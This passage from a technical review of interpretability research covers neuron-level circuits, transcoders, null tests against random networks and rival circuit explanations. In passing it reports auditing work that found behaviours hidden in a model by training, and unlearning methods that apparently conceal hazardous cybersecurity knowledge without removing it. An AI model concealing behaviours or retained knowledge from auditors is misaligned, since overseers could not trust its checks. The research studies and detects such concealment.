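and adds a × d to the residual stream. The vectors w_gate, w_up and d are fixed weights, and σ is a smooth relative of ReLU. However complicated its triggers are, the neuron can write only along d, forwards or backwards.

When g is clearly negative, σ(g) is close to zero and the neuron does very little. When g is large and positive, σ(g) is close to g, so g = 3 and u = 2 give an activation of about 6, while g = 3 and u = −2 give about −6. In this range,

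gu = ¼[(g + u)² − (g − u)²],

so the neuron is strongly positive for inputs along w_gate + w_up and strongly negative for inputs along w_gate − w_up. These are different directions, and the texts that lie along them may have nothing in common. Someone who pools the two signs can therefore mistake two simple responses for one confused neuron. Most of the recent work treats each sign as a separate unit.

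### Two hundred neurons for a verb

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked how many neurons Llama 3.1 8B needs to make a verb agree with its subject, as in "The parents are" and "The parent is". They used four sentence patterns, with 300 sentence pairs for choosing neurons and 40 new pairs for testing. They ranked the neurons by estimated effect on the logit difference between the two verb forms, kept the highest-ranked and fixed the rest at their average activations.

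About 100 neurons were enough to control the choice of verb. With about 200, the circuit was almost perfectly faithful, and ablating only those 200 removed nearly all of the model's preference for the right form. Circuits made of SAE latents were no smaller. The model has about 459,000 MLP neurons, and the researchers counted the same neuron at two word positions as two.

Earlier comparisons had made neurons look far worse, partly because researchers measured the MLP's output, after the layer has added up all the neurons' vectors. The nonlinearity singles out individual neurons by acting on each one separately, but nothing comparable singles out individual axes of the output. Measuring the neurons themselves instead made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

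The remaining gap depended on the formula for estimating each neuron's effect. The usual formula, integrated gradients, averages the gradient over several steps between two inputs. Arora and colleagues switched to one called RelP:

1. Freeze the attention patterns, the rescaling factors and the nonlinear part of each gate at their values on this prompt.
2. Calculate the gradient of the logit difference through what remains.
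3. Multiply it by the change in the neuron's activation between the two inputs.

RelP also halves the gradient at each gated neuron, because the neuron's output is a product, gu, and giving both g and u full credit would count it twice. Neurons did somewhat worse than SAE latents with integrated gradients and about as well with RelP. So although the researchers trained nothing, their choice of formula affected how neurons compared with SAE latents. That choice could not have inflated the faithfulness scores by itself, though, because they tested every circuit on new sentences in the original model.

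A list of 200 neurons is far from an explanation. When Arora and colleagues removed connections instead of neurons, they had to keep about 100,000 connections to preserve 80 per cent of the behaviour. A diagram that large is unreadable, so they selected parts by hand for their main case study.

Anthropic's researchers had studied the Dallas question with a cross-layer transcoder. A later team studied it in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct using RelP, which picked out 257 neurons after the team had manually excluded 12. From the 257, the team chose 23 with "particularly meaningful descriptions", all written by a language model, and sorted them into six groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". The groups match Anthropic's categories, but the team already knew those categories when it chose the neurons.

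Interventions provide better evidence. When the team suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named the capitals of other states, and steering five of the six groups changed its top answer. The researchers chose the strength of each change from between −4 and 4 times the normal activation, so they had some freedom here too. They had less freedom when they tested one "say a capital" neuron in layer 23 on all 50 questions in their dataset. On most questions, changing this neuron alone could make the model answer with the state instead of its capital.

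### Transcoder features that copy neurons

Stepan Shabalin and Mateusz Piotrowski noticed that attribution graphs made from neurons and from transcoders often contained nearly the same nodes. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, they call a transcoder feature a neuron feature if its encoder direction matches one of a neuron's two input directions and its decoder direction matches the same neuron's output vector, both with a cosine similarity above 0.7. They lowered the threshold to 0.6 for some analyses.

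They examined 13 published transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. In the later half of each model's layers, neuron features made up 4 to 31 per cent of the dictionary but 14 to 59 per cent of the active features, because they are active far more often than other features. Neuron features were the majority of active features in seven of the 13 transcoders. In the last third of the layers, they made up at least 40 per cent of the nodes in attribution graphs for every transcoder but one, so someone reading such a graph is often looking at ordinary neurons without knowing it.

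The transcoder features that copy neurons affect the model's output. An earlier study had traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in one layer. When Shabalin and Piotrowski removed the contributions of the transcoder features matching those neurons, the model's accuracy at addition fell from 94.3 to 30.6 per cent.

They then asked whether the remaining features reflect the model or the way the transcoder was trained. Most of their tests used layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, which has 10,240 neurons, or 20,480 counting each sign separately. One test was whether a feature reappears when the same transcoder is trained from a different random start. These are the results for TopK transcoders of three sizes:

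| Features in the dictionary | Found from both starts | Neuron features | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 8,100 | 7,600 |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 14,200 | 12,600 |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 11,500 | 10,500 |

A dictionary about 30 times larger had little more than twice as many stable features, and about half of those still matched single neurons. But the result depends on the dictionary's design. A JumpReLU transcoder with about 262,000 features had 67,000 stable ones, and only 13,000 of its features matched neurons. That leaves at least 54,000 stable features that matched no neuron, which Shabalin and Piotrowski don't explain. Their claim that only neuron features correspond to something stable in the model is therefore too strong.

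The second test was the Jacobian comparison mentioned earlier. Neuron features alone matched the layer as well as the whole transcoder did, with a cosine similarity of about 0.3, while the other features alone reached about 0.05. The difference is large, but the test covers only very small changes to the input. Olah's reservation about Jacobians also applies, since a feature that correctly isolated one of a neuron's several functions would look unfaithful.

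The third test measured how far training had moved each feature. In a TopK transcoder, the encoder directions of neuron features kept almost no similarity to their random starting directions. The other features still had a median similarity of 0.48 to theirs. Two random directions in this model typically have a similarity of about 0.02. A JumpReLU transcoder again differed, as most of its active features had moved far whether or not they matched neurons.

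Shabalin and Piotrowski also started some transcoders from the neurons' own input directions. After training, 92 per cent of the features were still fairly close to a neuron (similarity above 0.5), compared with 11 per cent after a random start. These transcoders reached the same loss as the randomly started ones, and did so faster. Two dictionaries can therefore fit a layer equally well with very different features. A feature that recurs across random starts or matches a neuron deserves more trust than one that does neither.

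### What dictionaries still do better

Neurons are worse than transcoders at reproducing a layer's output. Keeping only the few dozen most active neurons in each layer of Gemma 3 4B gives a result further from the true output than a constant guess. To fix this, Shabalin and Piotrowski trained a linear correction for each layer, a matrix of about 6.6 million weights in this model. The corrected neurons preserved the model's predictions better than transcoders did, as measured by KL divergence, but their reconstruction error was still higher.

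This result is weaker support for doing without training than it seems, because the correction is itself learned and was trained directly to lower KL divergence. The transcoders were trained to reproduce layer outputs and weren't tuned for KL divergence. The correction matrix acts after the neurons have been chosen, so it can't add a missing neuron, but it can change what the chosen ones write.

On the 113 classification tasks from Kantamneni and colleagues, probes on single neurons did better on average than probes on single transcoder features. For Gemma 3 4B, the neuron probe did better on 70 tasks and worse on 18. Most of the exceptions involved detecting a particular pair of words, so Shabalin and Piotrowski built a larger test with 1,500 phrases such as "social security". They selected the best neuron and the best transcoder feature for each phrase. The phrase appeared in the text that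 produced the strongest activation for 75.6 per cent of the transcoder features and 0.0 per cent of the neurons.

Probes on neurons still detected the phrases with a mean AUC of 0.988, so a high probe score did not mean that any single neuron represented the phrase. The transcoder's advantage also varied with its training. For Qwen 3 4B, a Matryoshka transcoder matched 21.7 per cent of the phrases, but a plain TopK one matched only 2.6 per cent, little more than the neurons' 0.6 per cent. It is also unclear whether the model has a separate representation of "social security" or the transcoder created one because the phrase is common.

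A smaller example gives a better reason to keep dictionaries. When Gemma 3 4B translated the Russian word for "red", three neurons in layer 22 were active, and each also responded to other things. Transcoder features that combined two to four neurons responded only to "red". On the texts where such a feature was active, the neuron's activations formed a distinct group, so the transcoder seems to have separated a meaning that the neuron really mixes with others.

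### Do neurons mix concepts?

How well neurons compare with transcoder features depends partly on how active a neuron has to be before its activity counts. In one of Shabalin and Piotrowski's tests, Claude Haiku 4.5 saw ten passages for each of two neurons and had to say which neuron another passage belonged to. It did about as well as it did for transcoder features when the passages were the ones that activated each neuron most, but noticeably worse when they came from the neurons' whole range of activity.

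One reply is that weak activity hardly matters. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion to Cammarata's essay, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that uses only some of its neurons for each token. Ablating the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations each time the model ran raised its loss by only 2.9 per cent. This is good evidence that the model relies mostly on strong activations for ordinary text. But an average can hide large damage to a few tokens. If the original loss was 2 nats per token, the rise is 0.058 nats per token. If all of it fell on one token in 50, the probability of the right answer at that token would drop by a factor of about 18.

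Besides the texts that activate a neuron, Tigges and colleagues also traced which earlier parts of the model drove it and which later parts used its output, then grouped these patterns into "modes". Most neurons had one mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. The grouping method might also find tidy modes for an arbitrary mixture of neurons, so the study includes random directions as baselines.

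Cammarata reports that in preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, which counted each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate units, roughly 90 per cent of units had one main function and about 7 per cent had two related ones. Another 2 to 4 per cent were not yet understood. Cammarata says these figures depend on the cut-off for weak activity and on what counts as one thing. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Some of its activity seemed unrelated until a closer look showed that the neuron was predicting the word "boat".

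Cammarata explains many odd combinations by how neurons develop during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy" at all. The account is plausible, and researchers can check it by saving copies of a model as it trains. But it also makes the word "related" flexible, since a person who wants to connect two topics can usually think of a link. The 90 per cent figure therefore depends partly on a judgement about which concepts are related. Cammarata calls the essay informal and its thesis a working hypothesis.

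In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) judge neurons by their effects on the model as well as by what activates them. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. The two have little to do with each other, but in both cases the neuron pushes the model towards the word "John". An automatic description based on the texts that activate the neuron had not mentioned John.

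Shone and Dunlap found that neurons add two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. This doesn't contradict the older finding that neurons respond to unrelated inputs. The John neuron has one output and at least two triggers, so it counts as mixed if judged by its inputs but not if judged by its output. The simple description can explain why the model said "John", but predicting when the neuron will be active requires knowing about both the software and the Gospel. Shone and Dunlap also confirm that facts are spread out, since making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. Most of those neurons, though, represent something related to the fact.

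*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that a neuron can mix concepts without superposition. Suppose a model stores two features in two neurons, one along (1, 1) and the other along (1, −1). Both neurons respond to both features, but the directions are perpendicular and the model has stored no more features than it has neurons. A rotation would separate the features, with no need for a large dictionary.

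In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) gives theoretical reasons to expect superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons. One is that superposition in both would cause too much interference. Another is that the stream needs compression more. In Gemma 3 4B, for instance, about 348,000 neurons across 34 layers write to a stream with 2,560 dimensions. Linsefors also cites the weight decomposition by Bushnaq and colleagues, which used fewer parts for the MLPs than there are neurons. If Linsefors is right, researchers could read neurons directly but would still need other tools to interpret the stream that connects them.

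### Descriptions written by agents

Nobody can label hundreds of thousands of neurons by hand, so Tigges and colleagues had AI agents run experiments on individual neurons and write short descriptions of them. In one of several tests of the descriptions, another model used them to predict whether a neuron would be active anywhere in a passage. It was right 95 per cent of the time when the alternative was random text. This test is fairly easy, because a description that mentions only Colorado would pass without anyone checking how the neuron responds to Utah.

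A harder test used the description to simulate the neuron token by token. The researchers ablated the neuron, replaced its activity with the simulation and measured how much of the damage this repaired. The simulations repaired 73 per cent of the repairable damage, but only for the neuron's strong activity. In another test, a model used the descriptions to write new texts, which activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. A badly wrong description would be unlikely to lead to such texts, but an incomplete one could. For example, one neuron in the study responds mainly to Colorado but has a rare second mode for tornadoes. A model given a description that left out the tornadoes could still write texts about Colorado that activate the neuron very strongly.

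In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a reply to the two Goodfire pieces, testingthewaters (2026) mainly criticises their choice of texts. testingthewaters praises the work but argues that a theory should predict what happens in new situations, and asks which prompts and documents the results came from. The reply proposes further tests on gibberish, jailbreaks, "glitch" tokens that make models behave strangely, and patterns that a model must learn from the prompt. It also suggests testing whether an explanation predicts the model's behaviour better than simply reading the prompt does.

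This is a reasonable demand, particularly since researchers had already found that the apparent meaning of a neuron in BERT can change with the dataset. A neuron that looks simple on web pages may do something else during a jailbreak, which is when a safety team would most want to rely on its label. But the critic doesn't report any such failure, so for now this is only a gap in the evidence.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested neurons on some of these less ordinary problems. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search selected the neurons without labelled examples, using automatic descriptions, the texts that activated each neuron most, and a reading of its output vector. The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.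 They steered models about as well as trained methods did.

Neurons have a more distinctive advantage for comparing two versions of a model. A fine-tuned model has the same neurons as the original, so a researcher can compare them one by one without training a dictionary for each version. Shone and Dunlap used this kind of comparison to help an auditor find behaviours that training had hidden in a model. They also examined models meant to have unlearned hazardous cybersecurity knowledge, and concluded that most of the unlearning methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

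## Checking any explanation: null tests, rival accounts and human readers

Several of the neuron studies compared their results with those from random directions, and other studies had compared SAE results with those from random networks. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, from December 2025, argues that every kind of explanation should be formally tested this way. It treats an explanation as a statistical estimate, like the measured effect of a drug. On this view, researchers should report how uncertain the explanation is and how often the same method would do equally well where there is nothing to find.

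### Twenty random copies

The dead salmon seemed to react to pictures of people because the analysis compared a great many small regions of its brain and didn't correct for this. Likewise, a researcher who tests each of GPT-2 Small's 144 attention heads at the usual 5 per cent threshold should expect about seven false positives even if no head matters. A standard statistical correction deals with that problem. It doesn't help with the sentiment probe on random BERT, which really does beat guessing. The paper's remedy is to compare the trained model with random copies of itself:

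1. Run the whole method on the trained model and record its score, T.
2. Make B copies with random weights and run the same method on each.
3. Count the copies that score at least T. If there are n of them, p = (n + 1)/(B + 1).

Suppose a probe answers a yes-or-no question correctly 80 per cent of the time, and probes on nine copies of the network with random weights score 58, 61, 63, 66, 68, 70, 72, 77 and 82. One copy did at least as well as the trained model, so p = (1 + 1)/(9 + 1) = 0.2, where the added 1s count the trained model itself. If training made no difference, the trained model's score would be equally likely to take any of the ten places in the ranking, so it would come first or second a fifth of the time. The random copies average about 69, so training added about 11 points, not the 30 that a comparison with guessing suggests. The lowest possible p is 0.1 with nine copies and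 0.048 with twenty.

The paper ran this test on BERT with 100 random copies. Sentiment probes did much better than guessing at every layer, but the test could not distinguish the trained model from the random ones at any layer. For parts of speech, it could distinguish them only at the middle layers. The other layers may still contain plenty of grammatical information, since much of it is already in the token vectors, but a probe's score there is not evidence that the model computed it. A third set of probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from Pythia-160M. The token vectors alone explained about 45 per cent of the variance, and passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38 per cent. The trained model's last layers did clearly better than the random ones, so here the model had added something.

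Different null tests suit different questions. Shuffling the labels shows how well the method can fit noise. Randomly rotating the activations shows whether single neurons are special, but it can't test a linear probe, which can undo the rotation. For a circuit, one useful comparison is the circuit for an unrelated task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that circuits made of whole components overlap heavily between tasks, because they contain largely the same MLP layers. Such a circuit may therefore reveal little about a task even if it is necessary for that task.

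Hand-written explanations are harder to test this way because the null test has to repeat the person's search for an explanation. A researcher could give a colleague a random network without saying so and see whether the colleague finds a plausible circuit in it. But OpenAI's team needed about a day to explain each of its simple circuits, so twenty such tests would take a month.

### Eighty-five circuits for one small network

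An explanation that passes a null test may not be the only one that would. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues looked for rival explanations in networks so small that they could list every candidate. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is on.

They first found the circuits and then interpreted them. They ran every possible subnetwork by itself and found 85 that got every answer right. For each of these circuits, they looked for ways to read every neuron as a logic gate that fitted its activations. They found 45,543 readings in total, an average of about 536 per circuit.

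They then worked in the other direction, first proposing algorithms and then locating them in the network. One algorithm computes "at least one input is on" and "not both are on", then combines the results. Another checks for "only the first input is on" and "only the second input is on". Both reached an interchange-intervention accuracy of 100 per cent, and between them they fitted the network in 159 different ways.

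These totals overstate the disagreement somewhat. In another XOR network, one neuron is least active when both inputs are on, more active when one is on, and most active when neither is. It detects "not both" if its range is split at −0.003 and "neither" if the split is at 0.321. The description "it responds to how many inputs are on" covers both, but the study allowed only on-off gates. The team also tried 56 formulas for XOR on this network, and four fitted perfectly. Two of the four use the same neurons and differ only in which value counts as true, while the other two add a redundant step. The ambiguity about location is more serious, because two neurons both carry "at least one input is on" and an explanation can name either one and pass.

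When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first search. Every network had more than one circuit explanation. Training a network on up to four gates at once reduced these numbers, so a language model that must use its neurons for many tasks might have fewer rival explanations. Beyond logic gates, the team found 3,209 working circuits in the last layers of a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones.

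### Can we live with several explanations?

Having several different explanations of a network may be harmless. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe the world differently but predict the same results. On this view, the explanations are all acceptable as long as each one lets people predict and control the network.

*The Dead Salmons* contains an example that tests this reply, using the kind of duplicate mechanism that the completeness test for circuits can expose. A model copies its input to two parts, A and B, and its output is on if either part is on. Here is what each possible circuit predicts:

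| | Input on | Input on, A forced off | Input off, A forced on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | On | On | On |
| Circuit with A only | On | Off | On |
| Circuit with B only | On | On | Off |
| Circuit with A and B | On | On | On |

All three circuits are perfectly faithful in ordinary use. Preferring the smallest doesn't decide between A and B, because they are interchangeable. But if someone trusts the A-only explanation and turns off A to disable the behaviour, the behaviour will continue. These circuits therefore differ from the two formulations of mechanics, which agree about every experiment. Rival explanations are tolerable for the uses that the tests covered, but for other uses only by luck. Testing more kinds of intervention can only shrink the set of explanations that fit perfectly, but in a large network nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish the rivals.

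We have good reason to expect rival explanations of a language model's behaviour. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* proves that circuits with little overlap can be faithful to the same task. Suppose four connections add 3, 1, 2 and 2 to the right answer's lead. Keeping the first two gives the same total as keeping the last two, and a model with millions of connections has an enormous number of such coincidences. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested, in models from three families, every subset of the neuron groups that a typical study would report. Alternative circuits were common when the model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident.

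Some of this variety may be superficial. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found structurally different circuits in Pythia models of up to 1.4 billion parameters that were functionally interchangeable, which supports the tolerant view. But *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether circuits also reproduce a model's mistakes, and found that they often don't. On indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small, the hand-written circuit and several automatic ones gave the model's answer on 97.3 to 99.5 per cent of the prompts the model got right, but on only 11.4 to 41.7 per cent of those it got wrong. A rule that always gives the right name would match the model on all of the first group and none of the second. These circuits therefore partly describe how to do the task instead of how GPT-2 does it, and they miss information needed to predict when the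 model will fail.

A higher faithfulness score doesn't reliably identify the better of two rival explanations. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) constructed pairs of circuits of equal size in which the score favoured the one that reproduced the intact model less well. Ablation changes the signals that a circuit receives from the rest of the model, and a circuit may score higher only because this change disrupts it less.

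### The songs, the dates and the briefcase

Most explanations depend at some point on a person deciding what a set of examples has in common. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed how this can go wrong in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. They collected the sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221 in BERT's final layer, separately from each source of text. The sentences from Quora asked what songs meant, those from Wikipedia described historical events and began with dates, and those from novels had characters taking things out of a pocket, a coat or a briefcase. A researcher who saw only one of these collections could have labelled the neuron confidently without noticing the other patterns.

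The team also ran a kind of null test on human readers. Two annotators looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing whether each set contained top examples or random sentences. Both found a pattern in 20 of 25 sets of a neuron's top examples and in 4 of 29 sets of random sentences, so they weren't simply imagining patterns. But they also found one in 27 of 33 sets of top examples for a random direction. BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction tend to be neighbours and share a topic. The topic changes with the dataset because each dataset occupies its own region of the space. Annotators also varied a lot, finding between 0.56 and 1.6 patterns per direction.

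Some directions did have a stable meaning. In 1.9 per cent of the pairs of neurons and common words that the team checked, the word became steadily more or less frequent as the neuron's activation rose in all four datasets, which would almost never happen by chance. The "neurons" in this study are single entries of BERT's 768-number output, not MLP neurons, so the study doesn't directly contradict the recent work on MLP neurons, but its advice to use several datasets applies to both. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) took its neurons' top prompts from a mixed collection of text and found that each neuron's prompts came from at least two sources, but it concedes that the illusion could still occur.

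### Hours of reading

Human readers also have limited time. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) estimated that understanding the circuit for a single prompt took a few hours, even when the prompt was only tens of words long. According to a joint report led by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, people have generated over 7,000 attribution graphs on Neuronpedia. At three hours each, reading them all would take one person more than ten years of full-time work.

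Language models could do some of the work of interpreting circuits. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* tested agents on 84 circuits with 163 components, mostly to see whether they could work out what each component does. The agents produced useful explanations, but no underlying model was consistently the best.

One test of any explanation is whether it helps someone else predict the model's behaviour. Barez and colleagues recommend showing people an explanation, asking them to predict behaviour on new inputs, and comparing their accuracy with that of people who had no explanation. They also suggest asking people to find the cause of an error or propose a fix. The comparison group is essential, especially if language models stand in for people. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that these models can bypass the explanation,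 for instance by working out the answer from the input.

Much of the human evidence concerns image models. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), people saw images that strongly or weakly activated one unit, then chose which of two further images would activate it more. Thirty people judged each unit in nine models, and scale alone did not make the units easier to predict. In the basic version of the task, the two images came from the extremes of the unit's range, so success doesn't show that people understood its ordinary activity.

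*How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021) set a harder task, asking 323 people to predict which of two interventions, each covering a different patch of an image, would change a unit's activation less. *Don't trust your eyes* (2023) reports that in two studies, people predicted better from natural images than from synthetic ones generated to show what a unit responds to. The network processes the synthetic images along very different paths from natural ones, although the synthetic images look like a more direct view of the unit.

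People might also predict well from a bad explanation. To measure this, *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) showed people heatmaps that overlapped by 100, 85, 70 or 55 per cent with the part of the data that separated two classes. Tests of circuits need the same control, because if readers predict as well with a deliberately altered circuit as with the published one, their success isn't evidence for the published one.

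### What there is to inspect

Explanations differ in how much they give a reader to check:

| Explanation | What a person can read | New inputs | Second attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written indirect-object circuit | 26 heads with stated roles | The model often succeeds where the stated procedure can't | Same heads, more connections |
| Linear probe | A direction for each label | Can fail on another dataset | Relabelling the Othello discs changed the conclusion |
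| Learned mask | A list of parts without roles | Many masks chose the wrong pronoun | Random starts gave different rules |
| SAE | Tens of thousands of labelled latents | The "living room" latent missed French | Two seeds shared 42 per cent of latents |
| Attribution graph | A labelled diagram of one prompt | Needs a new graph for each prompt | Two transcoder designs showed different steps |
| Natural language autoencoder | A few paragraphs per activation | Many specific claims were false | A false start gave false text and similar error |

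Size is a poor guide to how easy an explanation is to check. A mask with 30 nodes is about as small as the indirect-object circuit, but a reader has few claims to dispute unless the role of each node is stated. A compact proof lets a computer check the claims, though so far this has been done only for small models.

### Getting the same result twice

To repeat an experiment, a second team first has to get the code to run. In *The Story is Not the Science* (2026), an AI agent tried to re-run interpretability experiments, but missing packages and mismatched arrays stopped many of them. In one case, it repeated an experiment in which another agent had reported a circuit for predicting acronyms. It found an overlapping circuit, but the score was 0.72 in all three evaluation runs instead of the reported 0.66, which suggested a problem in the original evaluation.

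The result should also hold under small changes. *Certified Circuits* (2026) cites evidence that one popular automatic method finds markedly different circuits when researchers paraphrase the prompts. Biderman and colleagues cite work showing that the general mechanism tends to stay the same across training checkpoints and model sizes, while the particular neurons change. A claim about one numbered neuron may therefore fail to replicate even though a broader claim about the mechanism would succeed. Biderman and colleagues recommend testing on inputs where the proposed mechanism should still work but the likely shortcuts shouldn't.

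Repeating a study with the same kind of tool can reproduce the tool's errors, so agreement between different tools is stronger evidence. For addition, different tools give different accounts. One group found evidence that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them using trigonometry, much as the small modular-addition networks do with circles. Attribution graphs of the same task instead show what look like entries in a lookup table, with features for particular combinations of numbers, so another team could reproduce every graph and still miss the helix. Lindsey and colleagues think that the transcoders used to build these graphs can "shatter" geometric structures, because their training rewards them for preserving information but not its shape. Each graph also covers only one prompt, so it can show how a model adds 57 and 39 but not directly how it adds any two numbers.
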